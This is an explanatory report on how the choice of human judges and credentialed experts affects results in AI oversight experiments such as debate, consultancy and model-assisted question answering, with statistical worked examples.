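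Comparing one protocol's lead over another across studies is therefore safer than comparing accuracy itself. The lead was 10 points for both the university debaters and the contractors. But the standard error of the university figure is about 5 points, so the two true leads could easily differ by several points in either direction.

### How much judges differ within one study

The differences in accuracy between individual judges give some idea of how much the choice of judges could affect results. In the debates between people, the better half of the judges at New York University were each right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates.

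Some of this was luck. The judges averaged about eight such debates each, and a judge with a true accuracy of 84% has a 25% chance of judging all eight correctly. Picking out the top half of judges after seeing the results makes that half look more accurate than it is.

Michael and colleagues fitted a model that separates judges' skill from luck. It works in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct verdict. For debates between people, the average judge has log-odds of 1.8, or an 86% chance of a correct verdict. The variance between judges is 0.2, so the standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below the average has log-odds of 1.35 (79%), and a judge one standard deviation above has 2.25 (90%).

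For each of the other conditions, the model adds a variance for skills specific to that condition. With human consultants, this variance is 0.3, which brings the total to 0.5. The same calculation gives the following ranges, assuming that general and specific skills are independent.

| | One standard deviation below average | Average judge | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
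| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultant | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultant | 52% | 86% | 97% |

These estimates are rough because there were only 19 judges, but they suggest that results depend more on the judge in consultancy than in debate. A judge facing a human consultant has to think of objections alone, while in a debate the opposing debater raises them.

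This affects the comparison between the protocols. Debate's lead among human debaters would be about 20 points if a team recruited only people one standard deviation below average in both, but less than 5 points if it recruited only people one standard deviation above average. A weak pool would make debate look more valuable than it would be to skilled overseers, even if the experiment was otherwise perfect.

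Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, both in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Nearly all of the extra spread in consultancy came from cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer. Part of the difference in spread is expected because chance produces less variation as accuracy approaches 100%. Each contractor judged about 23 debates and 23 consultancies. If all of them had been equally skilled, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12/23), or 6.8 points, in debate and 8.6 points in consultancy.

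A team that mainly wants correct verdicts can rely less on any one judge by combining verdicts from several. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This gain was larger than the difference between their contractors and the university debaters. Pooling would not help where judges share a misconception, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

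### Experience and confidence

Liu and colleagues found that neither self-reported expertise nor high confidence was associated with accuracy among their 369 Prolific participants, so selecting judges with relevant experience or counting only confident verdicts would probably not have improved accuracy. Each participant judged from a single debate which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

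Participants rated their experience of judging debates, their experience of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective puzzles. On all three, those who gave higher ratings were no more accurate. Of the people who knew detective puzzles well, 42% were right, compared with 58% of those who hardly knew them. With a p-value of 0.048 and several such comparisons, this difference could easily be chance, and it would be a mistake to exclude people who know such puzzles because of it. Of the 107 participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven, fewer than half were right.

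Overall, about 52% of the participants were right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If a debate leaves most readers guessing, differences in expertise are unlikely to show up in their accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that expertise is useless in general, but it is a good reason not to accept people's ratings of their own expertise as proof that they have it.

Accuracy varied widely between mysteries. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, it ranged from 72% on a missing quarterback to 29% on a missing briefcase. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but it could come from the mysteries instead, because the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in the same two mysteries and always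 second in the other two.

Judges' confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy in the earlier studies. For debates that judges only read, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, which left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. At New York University, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only slightly better than the 84% for all verdicts.

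The contractors had weeks of practice and judged debaters who could quote a hidden text, while the Prolific participants had one short practice round. Either difference could explain why confidence predicted accuracy in one study but not in the other. A team that plans to weight verdicts by confidence should first use questions with known answers to check whether its own judges are right more often when they are sure.

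### The same protocol with two kinds of judge

The most direct way to measure how the choice of judges affects results is to run the same protocol with two kinds of judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using judges with different beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Prolific users and selected 34 who shared the scientific mainstream's views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

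The judges assessed factual claims about the disease, such as whether men often develop higher levels of antibodies than women. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which argued either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
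| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was three times as large among the mainstream judges as among the sceptics, because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points.

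Mainstream judges were easier to talk out of a correct answer than sceptics were. When judges began with the right verdict and the consultant argued against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges' final verdicts were still right, compared with 60.9% of sceptics'. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are also more likely to trust a fluent adviser who cites sources, though the study did not test this. The difference between the groups fits other evidence that the choice of judge affects results more in consultancy than in debate.

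The 10.5-point difference between the two groups' leads may still be due to chance. Its standard error is about 6.3 points if every session is treated as independent. Rahman and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person, and the interaction between belief and protocol was not significant (p = 0.13). The lead among the sceptics was not significant on its own either. A team could not safely report that debate works for one group and fails for the other.

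Debate's overall lead of 10 points may also partly reflect differences between the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more carefully selected and more practised.

The two sets of judges were about equally accurate before they saw any model output (63.2% and 61.4%), so the selected judges probably knew little more about COVID-19 than the others. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, the skill the experiment was meant to hold constant. Comparing the protocols among only the 51 judges would remove the effect of selection but not the effect of practice.

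Human and model judges differ more sharply. Khan and colleagues found that their strongest model judge was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 88% and 78% for human contractors. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points for the model and 10 for the contractors. Debate again looked more valuable with the weaker judge, mainly because that judge did so badly in consultancy.

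Kenton and colleagues used only language models as judges, which let them cover many more tasks, including mathematics and coding, without recruiting participants. Debate beat consultancy on all of their tasks when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also beat having the judge model answer alone when the judge could not see the text the question was about, but results were mixed on the other tasks. These results do not establish how human judges would have performed.

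Model judges can also match people's average accuracy while reaching different verdicts on individual claims. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o without any special instructions was right in 69.8% of debates, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%, but the model and human verdicts on individual claims agreed only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 58% of two-option questions (0.7² + 0.3²). When Rahman and colleagues gave the model the human judges' demographic details and beliefs, and let the debaters see them too, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human judges' accuracy. A team could use models to try out a protocol cheaply, but it would still need to test people to find out how a particular participant pool performs.

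To separate the effect of the judge pool from that of the protocol, a team needs at least two pools and two protocols, and must randomly assign each judge to a protocol. Both pools should see the same questions and the same recorded transcripts. If judges can ask questions, each pool will steer the debaters differently, so the pools will no longer be judging the same debates. Using recorded transcripts may lose little realism, since Khan and colleagues found that letting judges take part in the debate did not make them more accurate.

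Such a study would need about 2,500 sessions, before allowing for judges who take part more than once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10.5 points between two leads at the usual 5% significance level, it would need a standard error of no more than 10.5/2.8, or 3.75 points. The COVID-19 study had a standard error of 6.3 points with 896 sessions. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, reaching 3.75 points would take (6.3/3.75)² times as many.

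## How participants' own knowledge and effort changed results in model-assisted question answering

In model-assisted question answering, participants consult a chatbot or read its answer, then give their own. Their accuracy depends on the model's knowledge, their own prior knowledge, and how hard they work.

### What the 2022 participants already knew

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 study did better with the model than they or the model did alone. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The participants came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company that trained them and paid them at least $20 an hour. They earned no bonus for right answers but took the work seriously, and each sent in several pages of comments.

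The participants who answered the exam questions knew a fair amount, since they scored 57.2% unaided, far above chance. Pooling the four participants' unaided answers, weighted by confidence, gave 66.0%, matching the model's best score.

The two people Bowman and colleagues dropped had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the timed reading without help. A model that scored 66% at best could do little to help someone who scored 84% alone. The researchers thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not rule out cheating. They also acknowledged that dropping them made it harder to observe cases where the model didn't help.

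Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which takes no skill at catching a model's mistakes.

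The transcripts are only indirect evidence for this. People probably talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so long conversations would look harmful even if every message helped. The significance tests also treat about 400 answers from four people as independent.

But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose participants know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their unaided accuracy is then k + 0.25(1 − k), and 57.2% implies that k is about 43%. If the model is right on a share m of the questions they don't know, the strategy gives an accuracy of

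A = k + (1 − k)m.

If m is 57.2%, the model's score when asked directly, then A is 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. A match this close must be partly luck, because people have partial knowledge and misjudge what they know, and questions that are hard for the model are probably hard for them too.

For the timed reading, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on this task. They argue that the strategy would have been of little use because nobody could read the whole story in five minutes. Participants instead asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text, a real check on the model that requires no prior knowledge.

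### Why the advantage shrinks as models improve

Under the strategy, the participants' lead over the model is A − m, which simplifies to k(1 − m).

| Model's accuracy | Participants know 10% | Participants know 43% | Participants know 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 4.3 points | 18.4 points | 30.0 points |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 10.7 points | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 1.0 point | 4.3 points | 7.0 points |

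A team could raise its lead from 4 points to 30 by hiring better-informed people, without changing the protocol. With the same people, the lead falls from 18 points to 4 as the model improves. The 4-point figure may be too high, because the formula assumes the model is as likely to fail on questions the participants know as on any others. If a better model can answer every question the participants can, the lead is zero.

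In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave MMLU questions to 650 Prolific workers, some of whom worked with GPT-4o. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results, and the column before it shows the scores of participants who could use the model straight away.

| Subject | Participant alone | GPT-4o alone | Participant with GPT-4o | Answering if known, otherwise deferring |
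|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 88% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 74% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 90% |

Participants gained most from the model in high school mathematics and physics, where their unaided scores were much lower than the model's. With its help, they scored higher than the model only on moral scenarios, where their unaided scores already matched the model's, and that difference was not significant. In every subject, they scored well below what the strategy would have given them.

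Deferring to a chatbot takes some skill. In a study by Chang and colleagues, participants had to put questions to GPT-4o in their own words because the researchers had disabled copy and paste. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right when given the full text but that participants got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. Participants had often left out a detail or asked something slightly different. A button that sends the exact question would remove much of this problem, and Recchia and colleagues included one in their first experiment.

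### Questions that participants could not answer alone

For that experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. Each of the 192 Prolific participants got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Before consulting the model, participants were right 55% of the time, which implies they knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest.

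The researchers had planned to exclude anyone with experience in these fields but lifted the restriction after many participants dropped out of an earlier test. The change seems to have mattered little. Participants answered correctly in 72 cases where the model was wrong, and they reported already knowing the answer in only one of those cases.

GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. After talking to the model for a median of about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who first read arguments for both sides scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though they helped on the questions the model got wrong.

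Participants corrected the model on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong, or 38%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. Correcting the model raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while overruling it when it was right lowered their accuracy by about 13.

In 40 of the 72 corrections, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Some people can evidently catch errors in a subject they don't know, but these participants did not do so reliably enough to do better than simply accepting the model's answers.

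Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no significant difference. However, nobody earned the bonus, which depended on whether another AI system became more accurate by imitating the participant's way of questioning, rather than on right answers.

### Paying for more commitment

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted participants who would work harder. They used Upwork to hire 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had all done well on a short trial task. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, on the same subjects except that surgery replaced medicine. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes checking it online, and recorded their screens. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

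| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 Prolific workers | 106 Upwork freelancers |
| Questions each | 4 | 48 |
| Time per question | About 7 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Web search | Forbidden | Part of the task |
| Model | GPT-3.5, in conversation | GPT-4, one written answer |
| Extra help for half | Arguments for both answers | Suggested research questions |
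| Accuracy without the extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the model | 75% | 75% |

Without the extra help, the freelancers were 5 points more accurate than the Prolific workers. Commitment may explain some of this difference, but so may having more time, web access, a different model, or no need to question the model. The experiments can't separate the effects of these factors, and neither group outperformed the model.

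The second pool was also much more expensive. At $17.50 per question, each freelancer earned at least $840, or about $89,000 for all 106. The Prolific workers cost about £3,500 between them. In return, the researchers got 5,088 judgments, compared with 768 in the first experiment, along with recordings and written explanations. (They did not always get the person they had hired, since at least one freelancer passed the work to someone else.)

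Participants' explanations help to show why 20 minutes of research added so little. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. The suggested research questions didn't help much either, since experts thought that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of the questions would point a non-expert towards the correct answer.

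Another ten people answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 among the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

Seeing the model's answer first may have moved both strong and weak researchers' scores closer to the model's own 75%. This is tentative because there were only ten participants in this group, and they were outside the randomised comparison. If the effect is real, a team that shows participants the model's answer at the start will gain little from recruiting better researchers.

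Partway through the experiment, the researchers began paying $15 for each correct answer, and accuracy among participants without the suggested questions stayed at 74%. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, and only 39 people worked under the new terms, so a modest effect of pay could have gone unnoticed.

Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how much probability participants gave to the right answers. But only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 reported legal experience, and the analysis averaged any benefit over all four subjects. If surgery made up a quarter of the questions, a doctor's 10-point advantage there would shrink to 2.5 points overall, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in a group of 16.

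### When practice replaces the model's help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) followed one pool of Prolific participants over several rounds, which makes the effect of practice easier to see. Participants searched the web to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. In the first round, they were right 75.1% of the time without AI help. In a later round, after practice on this task and similar ones, they reached 82.7%. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7%.

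The researchers tested different kinds of help on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. In the middle round, unaided participants were right on 67.3% of these, and showing participants the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. By the last round, unaided participants were right on 74.1%, and the same material no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

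A team would have recommended the quotations if it had tested only the less practised participants, but not if it had tested only the last round. Practice may not be the whole explanation, since weaker participants may have left the pool. Participants also slowed from 25 ratings an hour in the first round to 13 later on, although most of them then had AI material to read. In the middle round, an accuracy bonus worth an extra hour's pay per hour worked raised unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences by only 1.6 points, which was not significant.

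Jain and colleagues also found that people who were less accurate than the AI overall could still improve its results. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used the participants' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the first-round participants 71.3%. The combination scored 89.3% on the full set, higher than the AI alone, and 91.3% when participants could see the quotations. Because the AI's confidence determines who answers, participants don't have to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Recruits for such a system need to do well on the cases where the AI's confidence is low, and their average score may not show whether they do.

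Experts can also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, asked experienced tutors and people with no tutoring background to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. Both groups had advice from AI models, the best of which was right 88% of the time. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently and became more accurate, especially when the advice was correct. The tutors often overruled correct advice, so they missed some of the possible improvement. People with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The tutors' independence might well have been an advantage if their advice had come from a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

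Asking participants to answer before they see the model's answer lets researchers separate what participants know from how they use advice. Chang and colleagues did this with about half of their participants. After working with the model, these participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Answering first made little difference to final accuracy with GPT-4o, so the extra step mainly adds time.

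## Recruiting and verifying credentialed domain experts

In an oversight experiment, experts can write the questions and correct answers, act as overseers, or answer the questions unaided to set the level that assisted non-experts try to reach. A property lawyer could do any of these jobs for the deed question, but shouldn't do more than one.

People who wrote the answer key can't serve as overseers, because they already know the answers. They also can't be used to measure expert accuracy, because their own votes helped decide what counts as correct. Suppose three experts are each right on 70% of two-option questions, their errors are independent, and their majority verdict becomes the key. Each expert disagrees with the key only when both colleagues vote the other way, which happens on 21% of the questions. Each expert's measured accuracy is therefore 79%, nine points too high.

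Filtering questions can also inflate expert scores. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians answer 319 hard medical exam questions that already had an answer key, and kept the 222 on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the key. One clinician answered all 319 and agreed with the key on 52%. The filter kept all the questions on which that clinician agreed, so the same clinician scores 75% on the filtered set. The filter is a sensible way to remove doubtful questions, but the expert baseline for the remaining questions has to come from someone whose answers weren't used in the filtering.

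GPQA is a 2023 benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, then other experts in the same field and skilled non-experts (specialists in other fields) tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts answering the questions, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field, scored 65%. The non-experts scored 34%, against 25% for guessing, despite having full web access and averaging over half an hour per question. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's author, the expert later recognised their own clear mistake. Discounting those mistakes raises the experts' score to 74%.

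Many researchers use only the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gap between the two groups, which is what makes the subset attractive for sandwiching. Some experts were lucky and some non-experts unlucky, so new recruits of the same kind would score closer together. A team using Diamond should test its own experts and non-experts.

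### From a definition of expertise to a working panel

Recruitment starts with the task, because a job title is a poor guide to what an overseer needs to know. Eight chemists who answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, averaged 73.3%, but one reached 94.1% within his own domain. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) counted people as experts only in areas where they had published a first-author, peer-reviewed paper. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, accepted licensed physicians of any seniority whose clinical work involved assessing skin conditions.

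The most common mistake is hiring experts from the right profession whose background doesn't quite match the task. Most of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* were British general practitioners, but the questions came from American exams. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key, and the researchers could not tell whether the question was hard, the key was wrong or the two countries' standards differed.

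Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries by emailing them directly. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers through internal networks at a NASA research centre. Other common routes are alumni lists, freelance sites and firms that supply experts for AI training. Personal contacts are quick and make it easier to confirm who somebody is, but they tend to produce a panel of people with similar training and perhaps an unusual interest in AI. The physician trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) recruited through social media links in five days. Its enrolment questionnaire asked about hospital, department, years of practice and attitudes towards language models. The question about attitudes is worth copying because it shows how keen the volunteers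 are.

Researchers need to verify that an applicant's degree or licence exists and that it belongs to the applicant. Many licensing bodies publish registers, and a university will often confirm a degree if the graduate consents. Checking photo identification on a video call, or corresponding through the applicant's work email, helps to connect the record to the person. For *GDPval*, a comparison of human and AI work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required four years' experience, a strong CV, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

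The common mistake is to treat a self-description as a verified credential. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, used 92 "domain experts" recruited through Prolific's degree filters and paid about $14 an hour, while GPQA's experts earned almost $100 an hour. The Prolific recruits averaged about 2,524 approved submissions. They may well have had the degrees, but that record suggests frequent online study participants rather than mid-career specialists. Degree filters also do little to prevent false identities.

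Applicants with genuine credentials still need to try the task before they are recruited. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, take an exam in their field and then complete a sample task under the real instructions. A senior expert reviews their work on the sample. An exam alone would test knowledge of the subject, but overseers also have to find the fault in someone else's answer. The expert baselines in *FindTheFlaws* show that experts can reach the correct verdict on an answer and still misdiagnose its fault.

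| Material | Who judged | Right about whether it was flawed | Described the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Legal arguments | One attorney | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgical arguments | Majority of three clinicians | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | One specialist | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about computer code | Programmers | 92.2% | 59.6% |

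The last column is approximate because it relies on a language model to match descriptions of errors. But the gap in law and programming is wide enough that a trial task should ask applicants both whether there is an error and what it is.

Finally, the work has to fit around the experts' jobs. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes per question, so a clinician assigned 35 questions needed around 17 hours. Chanda and colleagues put 16 questions in a single online session of 20 to 30 minutes. The NASA researchers booked individual two-hour interviews. A team that asks for too much time will end up with too few experts, mostly those with the most free time.

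Small panels can detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(SD/d)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of individual scores. The rare-disease researchers expected an SD of 24 points and wanted to detect a difference of 16, which gives 35 physicians per group. Detecting 8 points would take about 141 per group, more than most teams can recruit.

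### Lawyers and lay readers with the same contracts

In a 2026 legal study, experience helped less than the job titles would suggest. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took three real contracts and hid a clause in each. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, then chose among four outcomes. In one, a musician cancels a show after a fall, and the question is whether the booking agency still gets its commission. (It does, because the hidden clause says so.)

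Arbel and Hoffman recruited 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, through alumni contacts. They also recruited 77 law students and, as lay readers, 465 Prolific participants who had passed an attention check.

Lay readers were right 55% of the time, law students slightly more often, and lawyers 59% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%. The lawyers' four-point lead over lay readers could be chance, because the standard error of the lawyers' score is about 5 points if each lawyer answered two questions, as each run of the models did.

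Although their average lead was small, lawyers did much better than lay readers on the musician's contract and a law firm's fee agreement, and worse on a supply contract for plastic bottles. The answer key for the bottle contract is debatable. Arbel and Hoffman call one of the wrong options sensible and another tempting, so some lawyers may have lost marks for a defensible reading. None of the readers was overseeing an AI system, so the study doesn't show how well lawyers would catch a model's mistakes. It does show that experts with impressive careers may start out only slightly better than lay participants. A team can check this cheaply by giving both groups the same pilot questions.

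### How disagreement between experts limits measured accuracy

Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreements and Pₑ is the share expected if each person handed out verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the case. Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 model answers.

| | Physician B accepts | Physician B rejects |
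|---|---|---|
| Physician A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Physician A rejects | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two experts judge the same 100 answers and agree on 80, so their observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.80. If each accepts 80% of the answers, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.38. If they agreed just as often but each accepted only half the answers, Pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each expert accepts answers.

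Raw agreement is more useful for estimating how much a flawed key will cost. If two experts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the accuracy of each. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

For the two physicians, A is 0.80 and p is about 0.89. If one of them writes the key, a perfect overseer would score 89%, and the other physician would score 80%. Measured differences between protocols would also be smaller than the true differences, multiplied by √(2A − 1), which is 0.77 here. A true gain of 10 points would be measured as 7.7, and detecting it would take about 1.7 times as many judgments. There is a strong case for paying three such physicians, because their majority vote would be right 96% of the time.

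That calculation fails when experts share a mistake. Two physicians who learned from the same outdated textbook will agree and both be wrong. Huang and colleagues warn that agreement can't reveal such blind spots.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) suggests that replacing outlying experts would do little to reduce disagreement. HealthBench is an OpenAI test in which physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Across 29,511 cases and 186 physicians, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts, while about 82% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. Judging within one's own specialty also made no detectable difference, but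 this test was weak because the study had to infer each physician's specialty.

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that experts disagreed, while questions without a settled medical answer produced no more disagreement than others. But this ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variance, so clearer questions would reduce disagreement only slightly.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends starting with a calibration batch full of difficult cases, letting annotators reconcile their differences, and sending any deadlock to a neutral expert. A team that does this should keep the verdicts from before the discussion, because agreement after two people have talked is weak evidence of how reliable either would be alone.

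### Whether credentials protect against wrong advice

Credentials did not predict who caught a model's mistakes in *FindTheFlaws*, although that is what would make them most useful for choosing overseers. Nine doctors shared the role of second clinician, and their agreement with the answer key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. The two without a British licence, a trainee and a foreign surgical resident, tied for the second-highest agreement. Most of the nine answered only about 35 questions, so chance could produce this small a spread even if the doctors were equally good, or could hide real differences between them.

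The single clinician's score of 57.7% on the filtered medical questions is also worse than it looks, because 160 of the 222 model answers were flawed and rejecting every answer would have scored 72%. The clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. The test was severe because the researchers had picked questions on which the model usually failed.

The PhD-level specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did little better, even though they worked in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They checked claims in AI-written research reports. Hidden test claims with known answers were mixed in, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the claims with planted errors.

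Trials with deliberately wrong advice measure over-reliance more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 registered physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on the strengths and faults of language models. Each diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

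Experience gives some protection against following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
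|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, so a qualification test with only sound model outputs would have missed the large difference between them.

The material a model shows with its answer may matter as much as who reads it. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from medical sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they thought none of the passages supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign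 the citations at random, so the cases with convincing citations may have been harder.

An oversight study should report how often experts give way when they were right and the AI was wrong, because those are the cases where an overseer is needed. A percentage of all decisions can make experts look less vulnerable. Chanda and colleagues' physicians switched from right to wrong in only 3% of all decisions, but they gave way in 35% of the cases where they had been right and the system wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, but that percentage includes the many observations where the AI was presumably right, so it should not be compared with the 35%.

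Experts can also overrule correct advice, as the Carnegie Mellon tutors did. Recruiting for seniority may reduce deference to a bad model but also lead participants to ignore a good one.

### Experts as overseers of models that outperform them

Experts no longer outperform models in many fields, which weakens the case for studying experts as overseers. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. In *FindTheFlaws*, models from early 2025 matched or beat the expert baselines on several datasets, though not on Lojban.

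Pairing physicians with a model that outperforms them has not reliably helped either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, who scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. In a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician. Physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

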